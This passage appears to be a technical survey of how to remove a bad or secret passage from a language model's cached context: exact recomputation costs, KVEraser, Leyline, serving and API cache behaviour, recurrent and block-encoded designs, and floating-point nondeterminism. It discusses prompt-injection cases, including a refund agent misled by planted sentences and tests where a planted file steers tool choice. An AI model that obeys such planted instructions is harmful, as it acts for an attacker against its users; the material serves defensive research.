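Suppose a coding agent reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, then a 500-token passage $e$ that later turns out to be bad, then another 30,000 tokens $s$. Rebuilding $s$ without $e$ takes $30{,}000\times2{,}000+30{,}000\times30{,}001/2$, or about 510 million token pairs. Processing a 500-token replacement for $e$ would take 1.1 million, about 450 times fewer. Keeping the cache for the instructions hardly helps, since recomputing them along with $s$ takes 512 million.

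Each token also passes once through the parts of the model outside attention, where the ratio is 30,000 tokens to 500, or 60 to 1. The ratio for total computation is therefore between 60 and 450.

For a given prefix, the computation needed for exact removal depends on how much text follows $e$, not on the length of $e$. With the same 2,000-token prefix, removal requires computing 0.2 million pairs if the passage is caught 100 tokens late, 2.5 million if it is caught 1,000 tokens late, and 70 million if it is caught 10,000 tokens late. If nothing follows the passage, there is nothing to recompute, which is a good reason to scan each tool result before the model processes more text, even if the agent has to wait for the scanner. In the refund agent's context, only the rest of a web page, a short plan, a question and an answer follow the planted sentences, so an exact repair would still take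 little computation.

Exact removal can be fairly quick. Li and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on a single A100 graphics processor and timed exact removal together with the answer to the next question. It took about 0.2 seconds in contexts of 1,000 tokens and 6.6 seconds in contexts of 32,000. An operator who has just found an attack can easily wait that long, but the same delay would seriously slow an agent that cleans up its context at every step. Most research on repairs that need less computation is aimed at that kind of agent.

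### Recomputing only part of the suffix

One way to save work is to recompute fewer tokens. Bojie Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested how few would do when a single field in a prompt changes. In one example the prompt lets an agent cancel an order only if its status is pending, and the status then changes to shipped. Recomputing only the field's own entries had no useful effect. On Llama-3.1-8B the decision moved by −3% of the distance to the right answer, whereas recomputing everything after the field moved it the whole way. (This was without written-out reasoning. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned first, refreshing the field alone was enough.)

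The influence was concentrated in a few later tokens. Replacing the entries of the eight most influential ones recovered 74–79% of the decision in three models, while replacing those of eight random later tokens recovered at most 3.5%. Repairing the right few entries can therefore restore most of an answer, and Yu and colleagues built a method on this. They cut the span out, correct the positions of the later keys, and recompute only part of the suffix. To select that part, they score every suffix token by how closely it matches the next question, then recompute whole sentences or paragraphs around the best matches.

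In their main test, they hide two numbers under the same key in a long text, delete one and ask the model for the other. Across five models and 96 cases, recomputing 2% of the suffix gave the right answer in 89.6–100% of cases. Success depended heavily on how the recomputed tokens were grouped. On Qwen3-8B, with the same scores and the same 2% budget, recomputing isolated tokens succeeded in 7.3% of cases, one continuous stretch in 75.0%, and several separate passages in 89.6%. They also tested 400 ordinary multi-step questions, inserting an irrelevant passage at three places in each and then deleting it. A 5% budget came within 0.1 percentage points of a complete rebuild on both models tested. It was only 1.16 to 1.43 times faster than the rebuild, because selecting tokens, correcting positions and writing the answer also take time.

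This repair doesn't fully remove the content, for two reasons. First, it refreshes only the entries needed for one question, and the model may use the others to answer a different question. Second, even the refreshed entries are not clean, because the model computes them while attending to earlier suffix entries that it has not refreshed. Yu and colleagues disclaim any privacy guarantee and warn that accurate answers don't show that confidential data has been erased.

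### KVEraser's learned replacement

By contrast, KVEraser (Li and colleagues, June 2026, revised in October) recomputes none of the suffix and relies entirely on the trained entries it puts in place of $e$.

The eraser is the model plus a trained add-on with about 0.6% as many parameters as the model. Given the cache of $p$, it reads $e$ and produces one key and one value per token, layer and head, which overwrite the originals. The replacement has the same length as $e$, so no later token changes position. The model then continues without the add-on.

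To train the add-on, the researchers had the unmodified model answer from the clean text $p\oplus s$, then adjusted the add-on until the model gave the same answer from the patched cache. The first stage used 80,000 Wikipedia documents, each with a stray 100-token passage inserted, and questions about what text stood next to a given phrase. The second stage used about 11,500 examples closer to the intended uses.

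They compared KVEraser with exact recomputation and four cheaper methods:

- Cut and shift deletes the span's entries and corrects the positions of the later keys.
- Instruction to forget leaves the cache alone and tells the model to ignore the passage.
- Repair after the gap recomputes the 15% of the suffix that directly follows the span.
- Repair near the question recomputes 15% close to the end of the context.

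In the controlled test, two numbers are hidden under one key, the earlier one is erased, and the model is asked for the number. Only the later number counts as correct. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the average time from the removal to the end of the answer.

| Method | Correct at 1K tokens | Correct at 32K | Seconds at 1K | Seconds at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | 100% | 100% | 0.21 | 6.64 |
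| Cut and shift | 0% | 3% | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Instruction to forget | 5% | 51% | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Repair after the gap | 22% | 29% | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| Repair near the question | 26% | 27% | 0.38 | 2.21 |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Results on Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, were similar. KVEraser was almost perfect from 1K to 32K tokens, and its time rose by 29.6% over that range, while the time for exact recomputation rose 17.6-fold. Some methods meant to save computation were slower than recomputation in short contexts because a failed removal often made the model write a longer, wrong answer.

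Qwen3-8B failed in different ways depending on the removal method. When told to forget, the model tended to give both numbers, which is a leak. After cut and shift or a partial repair, it often gave the right number along with others that matched neither, so much of the damage in those cases came from inconsistencies within the cache.

The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on data unlike its training examples. They used 822 questions about long documents with a misleading passage inserted, and 100 tool-choice problems in which a planted file contained an instruction to pick the wrong tool. The table shows how many times the model failed, and how many of those failures came from following the passage that the method had supposedly removed.

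| Method | Wrong answers (of 822) | Followed the misleading passage | Wrong tools (of 100) | Picked the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and shift | 329 | 168 | 72 | 53 |
| Instruction to forget | 625 | 388 | 38 | 38 |
| Repair after the gap | 165 | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| Repair near the question | 325 | 168 | 45 | 36 |
| KVEraser | 94 | 46 | 14 | 14 |

KVEraser clearly beat the other shortcuts. Exact recomputation took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool choices, but it was more accurate on both. All of KVEraser's wrong tool choices were the ones the attacker wanted.

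The instruction to forget did badly, even though Bojie Li found that a short correction appended to the context reliably overrides an outdated field. This is probably because a correction supplies a new value to use, while an instruction to forget only names something to avoid. Appending also leaves the existing cache valid. In a load test on vLLM, Li's corrections kept 98.5% of prompt tokens reusable, compared with 1% when the field was changed in place. A correction therefore works well for updating an order status, but it is useless for a leaked password because the password stays in the context.

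KVEraser has a related weakness when the removed text $e$ is secret. Li and colleagues seek only functional equivalence because the suffix entries still reflect $e$. The replacement entries also depend on $e$, because the eraser reads it to compute them. After the repair, every entry from the start of the gap onwards still depends on the removed text, except those in the lowest layer of the suffix. None of the tests used questions designed to extract that text.

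Someone has to find the span before the method can erase it, and the study covers only one continuous span per context. Longer spans weaken the method only slightly: a version trained on spans of up to 100 tokens scored 80.4% on spans of that length and 77.8% on spans of 1,000. Letting the eraser read part of the suffix did not improve its average score.

### Leyline and the choice between keeping and forgetting

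The methods so far that use little compute are meant to imitate a clean cache. In *Leyline*, Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler (2026) observe that an agent pruning its context may have reason to keep what it learned from the pruned text. Their system lets the agent, or a rule acting for it, send the serving software an instruction that specifies where the span starts and ends, what short text should replace it, and which of two modes to use.

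In the default mode, AMORTIZE, the software computes entries for the replacement text, rotates the position part of every later key, and leaves everything else in the later entries unchanged. The guarantee covers only positions, so the model should keep answering as though it had read the original text, with the later tokens renumbered.

In one small test, the prompt contains the calculation 25 + 9 = 34, which the software replaces with "[truncated]" before asking for the result. The model answers 34 if it reads the full prompt and 0 if it reads only the truncated one. After an AMORTIZE edit it still answers 34, although the calculation's own cache entries are gone. Ma and colleagues count this as a success under their definition. They also tested randomised edits on another model, Moonlight. In the 30 trials where the full and truncated prompts led to different outputs, the edited cache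 agreed with the full prompt in 25 and with the truncated prompt in none.

The other mode, FORGET, is for redaction, legally required deletion and faulty tool results. It uses the exact procedure, keeping the prefix and prefilling the rest again. Ma and colleagues did not test it separately because serving software already works that way. They included it so that whoever requests an edit has to say which guarantee it needs, much as a database client chooses how strictly to isolate its transactions. Because FORGET is not the default, an operator who deletes a secret without naming a mode would leave its influence in place.

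The AMORTIZE timings also suggest that recomputing after a deletion need not add much time. On prompts of about 17,000 tokens, AMORTIZE cut the median response time by at most 4.4% compared with ordinary prefix caching, which recomputes after an edit. It saved 5.3% on a replayed 50-step debugging session and was 0.6% slower on another. These results come from a few workloads on models that use a compressed form of attention called MLA, where position occupies a separate slice of each key. The same rotation worked less well on models with ordinary attention.

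### What serving programs do

Most serving programs follow the exact procedure by default. vLLM and SGLang both use prefix caching, so if the operator sends the transcript with $e$ cut out, the match ends where $e$ used to begin and the program recomputes all of $s$. By fak's account, neither program offers an exact way to remove a span from the middle and keep the cache entries that follow it. Ma and colleagues cite a September 2025 proposal for vLLM to reuse entries outside a matching prefix. The project closed the proposal as "not planned" in May 2026.

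llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, does offer a way. According to fak, its interface includes one command that removes a range of positions from a sequence and another that shifts the keys after it. Used together on the middle of a context, they amount to cut and shift, the method that failed in 72 of Li and colleagues' 100 tool-choice problems. Someone who wants an exact removal in llama.cpp should remove everything from the start of $e$ to the end and prefill $s$ again.

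After the edit, vLLM and SGLang keep the cached entries for $e$ and the contaminated suffix until memory runs short, then discard entries starting with those that have gone unused longest. The old entries can't affect the repaired conversation, whose tokens no longer match, but a new request that repeated the old transcript word for word before they were discarded would reuse them.

### What the commercial APIs recompute and keep

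Customers of a commercial API don't manage the cache directly. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, sends the full context with every request because the model retains nothing between requests, and that the API reuses whatever prefix matches exactly. Ma and colleagues surveyed the caching features of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found none that edits a cache in place. If a customer deletes a passage from the history and sends the rest, the API should therefore recompute everything after the deletion without the deleted passage, but the customer has only the provider's description as evidence of this.

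The old cache expires on a timer. Ma and colleagues report that Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default or an hour on request, with no command for deleting an entry early. OpenAI's default for recent models is 30 minutes.

The harder problem is text the model wrote after reading $e$. Recent Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the customer's program sends back with later requests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* ties each block to everything before it. If an earlier message changes, the API either rejects the request or drops the affected blocks, depending on a setting. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets, personal data or injected text to also remove every thinking block after the first place that content appears.

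Following that advice moves the refund agent beyond the edited-text standard but not all the way to the never-arrived one, because it removes the reasoning that led to the bad plan but leaves the answer telling the customer to keep the kettle. Discarding reasoning also has drawbacks. A post on Anthropic's engineering blog describes a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning from running sessions. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The requests also missed the cache, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

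Anthropic's automatic clearing of old tool results works differently, though an operator could easily mistake it for a removal tool. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the API replaces the oldest results with a placeholder before the prompt reaches the model. This invalidates the cached prefix, so the model reprocesses the text after the placeholder. By default, clearing starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. It selects results by age and has no setting for removing a specific bad passage.

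Clearing tool results also leaves related material behind. The model's tool calls stay unless the developer chooses to clear them too, and its later thinking blocks remain valid, including any that discuss the cleared result. If the developer has enabled the memory tool, Claude gets a warning before clearing begins and can save material from the results to a file. Keeping this material makes sense when the goal is to save space, but if a result contained a planted instruction or a leaked password, it would preserve reasoning that Anthropic's other guidance tells developers to delete.

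Compaction replaces old text with a summary. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, the API writes the summary into a separate block and drops every message before that block. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds options for keeping recent turns word for word and for preparing the summary in the background. The model writes the summary while $e$ is still in its context, so recomputing the cache afterwards does not remove $e$'s influence on the summary's wording.

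A readable summary can be searched for the removed content, but OpenAI's API instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that people are not meant to interpret. It sometimes also returns items kept from the earlier context. A developer who later learns that the old context held a secret can't search the encrypted item for it or cut it out.

To remove $e$, the developer has to discard the compaction item, delete $e$ from the original transcript and compact again. OpenAI suggests making later requests faster by leaving out the items that precede the latest compaction. This is harmless if the developer keeps a copy of those items elsewhere, but a developer who deletes them altogether cannot rebuild a clean context.

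### Models with a recurrent state

Everything so far assumes a cache with separate entries for each token. Some models replace attention, in all or most of their layers, with a recurrent layer that compresses the whole text into a state of fixed size. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, and linear-attention layers both work this way. In simplified form, such a layer updates its state at each token $t$ as

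$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t$$

where $b_t$ is what the token contributes and $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives. The layer computes both from the token's hidden state. Memory use stays constant however long the text grows, but there is no entry for $e$ to delete.

In a simple example, the state is a single number and $a_t=0.5$ at every step. After $p$, the state is 4. The removed span $e$ is one token that contributes 6, so the state becomes $0.5\times4+6=8$. Two suffix tokens then contribute 1 each, which brings the state to 5 and then 3.5. Without $e$, the state would have gone from 4 to 3 to 2.5. It is impossible to tell from 3.5 alone how much of it came from $e$.

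With a full record of every $a_t$ and $b_t$, an operator could correct this by arithmetic. The contribution of $e$ has shrunk to $6\times0.25=1.5$, and subtracting it leaves 2. The extra step also halved the contribution of $p$ from 1 to 0.5, and restoring the lost 0.5 gives 2.5. But this works only in the first layer. In higher layers, the model computed the suffix's $a_t$ and $b_t$ from states that included $e$, so those values are wrong and only rerunning the suffix can correct them.

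Exact removal therefore needs a copy of the state from before $e$ arrived. The operator restores that state and runs the model over $s$. In a fully recurrent model, the work grows in proportion to the length of $s$, without the quadratic term that attention adds, so the coding agent's 30,000 tokens take 30,000 steps regardless of the prefix's length. If the operator saved no state, the model must also reread $p$.

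It would be impractical for the serving software to save a copy after every token, since each copy holds the full state of every layer. Saving one before each message or tool result is a reasonable compromise. For the refund agent, the nearest copy would date from just before the policy page. The planted sentences are in the middle of that page, so the model would reprocess the genuine text above them and then go straight to the text below.

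A recurrent model doesn't keep a separate entry for each token, so removing even the last passage requires a state saved before that passage. Many newer models mix recurrent and attention layers. To remove a passage from one of these models, the operator has to cut back the cache in the attention layers and restore the saved state in the recurrent layers, both to the same position in the text. A cached prefix can therefore be reused only up to the last position at which the software also saved a state.

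## Model designs in which a passage can be deleted exactly

If a model encodes each passage independently of the others, deleting a passage's entries leaves no trace of it in the rest of the stored context. This avoids most of the recomputation that exact removal otherwise requires. Wang and Liu built such a model, SMem (short for "static memory"), and described it in September 2026. It needs training from scratch, so an operator cannot convert an existing model.

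### How SMem stores and reads text

SMem divides the context into blocks of 64 tokens and handles them with two components, an encoder and a reader.

1. The encoder processes each block alone. Every token in a block can attend to every other token in it, including later ones, but to nothing outside it.
2. The encoder produces one row of numbers per token. Each row also reflects the block's index, meaning its place in the context. Once stored, a row never changes.
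3. The reader predicts the next token. In each layer, a token attends first to the earlier tokens of its own block and then to the stored rows of all earlier blocks.

The reader's intermediate results depend on everything it has read, but it uses them only within the current block and never writes them into the stored rows. When a block is full, the encoder computes the block's rows from its text alone, so a removed passage can't affect later entries through the ones in between.

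### The exact-editing theorem

Let $\mathrm{Enc}_\theta(C_j,j)$ be the rows that an encoder with weights $\theta$ computes from block $C_j$ at index $j$. If $S$ is the set of indices currently in memory, the memory is

$$M_S=\biguplus_{j\in S}\mathrm{Enc}_\theta(C_j,j)$$

where $\uplus$ pools the rows and keeps duplicates. For every block $k$ in $S$ and every choice of weights,

$$M_S\setminus \mathrm{Enc}_\theta(C_k,k)=M_{S\setminus\{k\}}$$

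Removing block $k$'s rows leaves exactly the memory the model would have had if it had never encoded block $k$ and had given the other blocks the same indices. This is because no other term in the union depends on $C_k$. The result follows from how the model's parts are connected, so it holds even for random weights. By contrast, how well KVEraser's learned replacement works depends on its training.

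The theorem also gives *path independence*, meaning that the memory depends on which blocks it holds, not on the order of insertions and deletions. Errors therefore can't build up over many edits. Godin and Lamontagne describe the same principle for data structures in general, which hide their history whenever each possible content has a single fixed representation. SMem meets this condition by keeping its rows in index order.

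Suppose four blocks hold one token each, with contents 0, 3, 0 and 0. The encoder adds a tenth of the index to the content, and the reader, working in block 4, averages the rows of the earlier blocks.

| Case | Rows available to the reader | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.1, 3.2, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Block 2 deleted | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Block 2 never encoded, other indices unchanged | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 |
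| Fresh run on the shortened text, blocks renumbered | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 |

After the deletion, the reader must process block 4 again, because it computed 1.2 while block 2 was still in memory. In SMem, the reader reprocesses at most 64 tokens, however long the context is.

The deletion gives 0.2, as the theorem guarantees, but the edited-text standard requires 0.15. To produce 0.15, the operator has to re-encode every later block at its new index. That work grows linearly with the length of the suffix, without the quadratic term of an ordinary transformer. Wang and Liu also trained a variant, SMem+RoPE, whose rows carry no index, so the operator can renumber whole blocks without re-encoding them.

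Real passages rarely fill whole blocks. If the two planted sentences on the refund page share a block with genuine policy text, the rows for that text depend on them, including the rows for words that come before them. The operator must delete the whole block and encode the clean remainder again. Closing the gap completely would also shift every later block boundary, so all the later text would need re-encoding.

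### What the tests measured

The bitwise identical results over 100 random edit orders came from a reference program with random weights and high-precision arithmetic. Getting identical results requires arrays of the same shape, rows in a fixed order and software that always adds numbers in the same sequence. Deleting rows involves no arithmetic, but reading them does, and this can reintroduce rounding differences. SMem's fast serving path, which runs the reader on the last block only, produced logits within $4.7\times10^{-5}$ of a full pass and the same top token in every test.

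Wang and Liu also tested deletion on trained models. They planted a key and a value in ordinary text, deleted the block that held them, and asked for the value. Across 40 combinations of model, context length and distance, the models answered correctly in 3–82% of trials before the deletion and gave at most one correct answer in 384 trials after it. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

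SMem was faster than a transformer recomputing its suffix when the time for a deletion was measured together with the next token. It was 8.5 times faster in the least favourable case, a 160-million-parameter model with 512 blocks (about 33,000 tokens) and a deletion near the end. With 4,096 blocks and a deletion near the beginning, it was 452 times faster. At 1.5 billion parameters and 4,096 blocks, SMem took about an eighth of a second and the transformer took 14 to 30 seconds.

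Those contexts are 32 to 256 times longer than the 1,024-token contexts used in training, so the timings don't show that SMem would answer well at such lengths. Even at 4,096 tokens, SMem found a value planted 31 or more blocks back in only 14–28% of trials with one training recipe, and in 0–11% with a better-tuned recipe. The transformers in the same tests scored 2% or less.

### The price in prediction quality

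Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Wang and Liu compared SMem with transformers of the same size trained on the same web text. One training recipe used the full learning rate from the start, and the other raised it gradually (warmup).

| Parameters | Recipe | Transformer | SMem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | No warmup | 29.72 | 28.32 | −4.7% |
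| 160M | Warmup | 26.51 | 26.96 | +1.7% |
| 410M | No warmup | 21.26 | 20.32 | −4.4% |
| 410M | Warmup | 19.10 | 19.50 | +2.1% |
| 1.5B | No warmup | 14.46 | 14.26 | −1.4% |

The warmup rows are the fairer comparison because both designs do better with that recipe. SMem's disadvantage grew to as much as 2.8% when Wang and Liu tried higher learning rates.

However, these transformers use an older way of marking positions. SMem's perplexity was 7.4–8.5% higher than that of transformers with RoPE, and SMem+RoPE narrowed the gap to 3.4–5.5%. Neither comparison extends to 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap at larger sizes remains unknown.

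The likely cause is that the encoder must represent a block without access to the text before it. If a block begins "She refused", the encoder has no information about who refused. To isolate this effect, Wang and Liu trained pairs of models that had no separate reader and differed only in whether attention could cross block boundaries. Confining attention to the block raised perplexity by about 17%. The increase came from rarer words that had already appeared in an earlier block, which SMem's reader can look up.

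### Where the guarantee stops

A deletion leaves a gap in the block numbering, which can influence answers, as the difference between 0.2 and 0.15 shows. The gap also reveals that something was deleted. Cohen and colleagues explain that some hash tables similarly leave a "tombstone" in place of a deleted entry.

The agent's own words are a larger problem. If the refund agent's plan fills a later block, its rows depend only on the plan's wording and index. That removes the hidden channel that Penaloza and colleagues' models learned to use, but the plan still contains the instruction to approve the refund.

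*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) makes the limit precise by allowing software to keep a cached state only if that state is independent of the removed content, given the remaining inputs. Under the edited-text standard, the agent's plan counts as an input, so SMem may keep the plan's rows. SMem must delete those rows too under the never-arrived standard, because the plan is then an output of the contaminated run.

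Deletion also doesn't change the model's weights. In a small copying experiment, Wang and Liu deleted every block that contained evidence for the answer, and accuracy fell from about 60% to 36%. About half of the remaining accuracy persisted when the model had no access to memory, so that half came from the weights and the text around the question. An operator who deletes a customer's address from memory therefore can't promise that the model will never produce it, since the address may have been in the training data.

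### Designs whose reader mixes the passages

Other researchers encode passages separately to avoid processing the same document twice. Their designs also allow exact deletion, but the part of the model that reads the passages needs more repair than SMem's.

*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) proposes a design for question answering in which each retrieved document is a block that attends only to itself. The final block, usually the question, attends to everything. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) keeps this arrangement. After a deletion, the software re-rotates the keys of the remaining documents and recomputes the final block. The documents need only re-rotation because their keys were computed without the deleted text.

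The model computes each of the agent's replies as part of the final block, so the reply's cached entries reflect every document in view. The software must either recompute the reply after a deletion or re-encode it as a separate block once it is finished.

*Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (Yen, Gao and Chen, 2024) presents CEPE, which adds a small encoder to an existing model. The encoder reads the context in chunks of 256 tokens without recording where each chunk falls in the whole text, so deleting one leaves no gap in the numbering. *You Need an Encoder for Native Position-Independent Caching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents COMB, which likewise encodes every document from position zero. In both designs, the original model processes the question and its own output with full attention. Its computations for those tokens depend on the deleted document,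 so it must process them again after the deletion.

| Design | What to recompute after deleting a whole passage | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| SMem | Current block, plus later blocks if renumbered | 1.5B |
| Block-Attention | Final block | 8B |
| CEPE | All text held in the main model | 7B, plus 1.8B added |
| COMB | Question and all generated text | 15.7B, plus 3.5B added |

With these steps, all four designs meet the edited-text standard apart from rounding differences, provided the clean run uses the same design and divides the text the same way. The amount of computation saved depends on who wrote the suffix. If 25,000 of a coding agent's 30,000 suffix tokens are tool results stored as separate passages, COMB would reprocess only the other 5,000.

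Separate encoding need not reduce accuracy much. When Ma, Wang and Lan switched an 8-billion-parameter model to Block-Attention without further training, its average score on four question-answering tests fell from 66.1% to 49.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 70.0%, compared with 71.3% for a model fine-tuned on the same data with ordinary attention.

Recording which cache entries belong to which message does not replace encoding the messages separately. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) added such a record to the existing model Gemma 3, along with a gate that weights the stored entries. Deleting a message excludes its entries and recalculates the gate. The result agreed almost perfectly with an independent recalculation over the surviving entries. But Gemma had computed the surviving entries with ordinary attention while the deleted message was present, and an attack could still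 distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the message.

### Choosing examples so that deletion is cheap

Removed content can also affect which other texts enter the context. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for prompts that teach a task through a few worked examples. (A 2024 preprint, *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, presents the same method.) An operator picks perhaps four examples from a large collection to put in the prompt. If someone withdraws one of the four, deleting it from the prompt is not enough, because it may have influenced the choice of the other three. Exact unlearning requires the prompt that the selection method would have produced if the withdrawn example had never been in the collection.

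Random selection makes deletion easy because the operator only has to draw a replacement if the withdrawn example was in the prompt. Grouping similar examples into clusters and picking the one nearest each cluster's centre often gives better accuracy. But every example helps determine the centres, so each withdrawal would normally require clustering the whole collection again.

The researchers' method, ERASE, rounds the cluster centres to a coarse grid. Suppose 1,000 examples, each represented by one number, have an average of 0.4213, and the grid spacing is 0.05. The centre rounds to 0.40. Removing an example at 0.9 changes the average to 0.4208, which still rounds to 0.40, so the examples selected for the prompt stay the same unless the removed example was one of them. A full re-clustering takes more computation in a larger collection but becomes proportionally less likely, so the expected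 computation per deletion does not depend on the collection's size.

ERASE meets the never-arrived standard for future prompts, because the operator builds each prompt from the collection, which doesn't include the model's earlier answers. An agent that saves its own answers as new examples would lose that guarantee.

The examples also make every query longer. On one task, Muresanu and colleagues estimate that ERASE with two examples takes less computation than fine-tuning and retraining only if the operator answers fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion request. On another, the limit is about 40. ERASE matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on several, but not all, of 15 difficult tasks with the model LLaMA.

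### How far these designs are from deployed agents

Separate encoding works at useful sizes. Yen and colleagues tested CEPE on contexts of 128,000 tokens, but used only ten documents per dataset at that length. *MSA* (2026) processes documents independently and selects the relevant ones for question answering, and its memory is meant to scale to 100 million tokens. These designs were built for speed and capacity, but their results don't establish that an agent keeps working well after a deletion.

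SMem has the most direct evidence for exact deletion, but at a much smaller scale. Its training context of 1,024 tokens is about a hundredth of the length at which Anthropic's API starts clearing old tool results by default. With Wang and Liu's software, SMem models train 15–24% more slowly per GPU than the transformer baseline, and a developer would have to choose the design before pretraining. Wang and Liu trained their largest models only to predict web text, not to follow instructions or use tools.

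## Why the same text can produce different numbers

With exact arithmetic, recomputing the suffix would give the same state as a clean run. But computers store numbers with limited digits and round after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. Two runs on identical clean text can therefore end in different states if they order the operations differently. Anyone who compares a repaired agent with a clean one needs to know how much clean runs differ from each other.

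### Rounding and subtraction

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that in floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ leaves $10^{20}$ unchanged, and subtracting $10^{20}$ then gives 0. It also reports adding up four numbers and their negatives after each of 10,000 shuffles. The true sum is 0, but the additions gave 102 different answers.

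Rounding matters for any removal method that works by subtraction. Suppose a memory keeps a running sum to three significant digits and holds 23.4. A passage adds 1,230, and the result, 1,253.4, rounds to 1,250. Subtracting 1,230 leaves 20, so the passage's contribution is gone, but so is 3.4 of what the memory held before. If the passage had added 12, the sum would have been 35.4, and subtraction would have restored 23.4 exactly. The error therefore depends on the removed passage and can retain information about it. To recover the old state bit for bit, the operator has to restore a saved copy or recompute the state in the same way as before.

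Models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round coarsely. The popular BF16 format has 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078.

### How the batch changes the order of a sum

Each layer of a model adds up thousands of products for every token. The program that carries out one such operation on a GPU is a kernel, and it can group the additions in different ways. To add four numbers, a single core might compute $((a+b)+c)+d$, while two cores working in parallel would compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. Let $a$ be 1 and the other three 0.003, and round to BF16 after every step. In the first order, each addition gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, so the result is 1. In the second, $c+d$ is 0.006, which is enough to push the total up to 1.0078. (Kernels usually keep their running sums at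 higher precision, so real differences are much smaller.)

The fastest way to group the additions depends on how much work there is. Servers process several requests together in a batch. A large batch contains enough sums to occupy every core, so each core can do whole sums. A small batch would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum between several cores and combines their partial results. Kernels may also use different hardware instructions for different batch sizes, and each instruction can add numbers in its own order. The number of other requests on the server can therefore change how a request's results are rounded.

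In attention, the order of additions can also depend on how the software splits a sequence. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that processes positions in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new positions separately. With 80 cached positions and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 positions together would take only four blocks and would group the sums differently.

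This is one reason replaying a suffix after a cached prefix may not match a full rebuild. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared FP16 models running with and without a cache. The generated text diverged reproducibly for every model, decoding strategy and input tested. In FP32, the numerical divergence was at least eight orders of magnitude smaller.

### Why concurrency is not the usual cause

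A common explanation, which Thinking Machines calls incomplete, is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the kernel adds their results as they arrive. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*), a study of how much outputs vary, gives this explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from it as an example.

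A language model's forward pass typically uses no kernels that add results in order of arrival, because libraries have fast alternatives with a fixed order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. But when they multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix alone, the result differed from the same row of the full product. Both calculations were repeatable, but they added the numbers in different orders.

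A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches will give the same answers. Customers can't see or control the other requests in their batch, so for them the answers vary with the load on the server. These servers lack what Thinking Machines calls batch invariance, which means that an answer doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch. Thinking Machines points out that servers running on other kinds of processor lack it too.

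*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation can give a request different bits when the shape of the batch changes. If the shape is fixed, they give the request the same bits in any slot. One common method of combining results from several GPUs does not guarantee this, so a request's slot can also affect its results on a multi-GPU server that uses that method.

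### How far clean runs drift apart

Thinking Machines sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When they switched to kernels that fix the order of summation, all 1,000 completions were the same, so the variation came from rounding.

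Gond and colleagues measured the same pattern across many prompts. They ran 350 requests, each with 512 output tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a server receiving six requests per second. Outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely, but most had almost no further run of matching tokens after the first difference. This measure exaggerates the change in meaning because one extra word shifts every later token out of place, even if the rest of the text is the same.

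In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same answer when run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the answer differed from token 58 onwards. Repeated trials did not reproduce that pattern, so a single trial is weak evidence of how often such differences occur.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain why two runs can agree for a long stretch and then suddenly diverge. Rounding changes the token that greedy decoding picks only if it shifts the gap between the top two logits by more than the gap itself. Across 2.6 million positions, the median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the next. But at about 1% of positions, the gap was below 0.1.

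If each token has a probability $p$ of changing, the probability that an output of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

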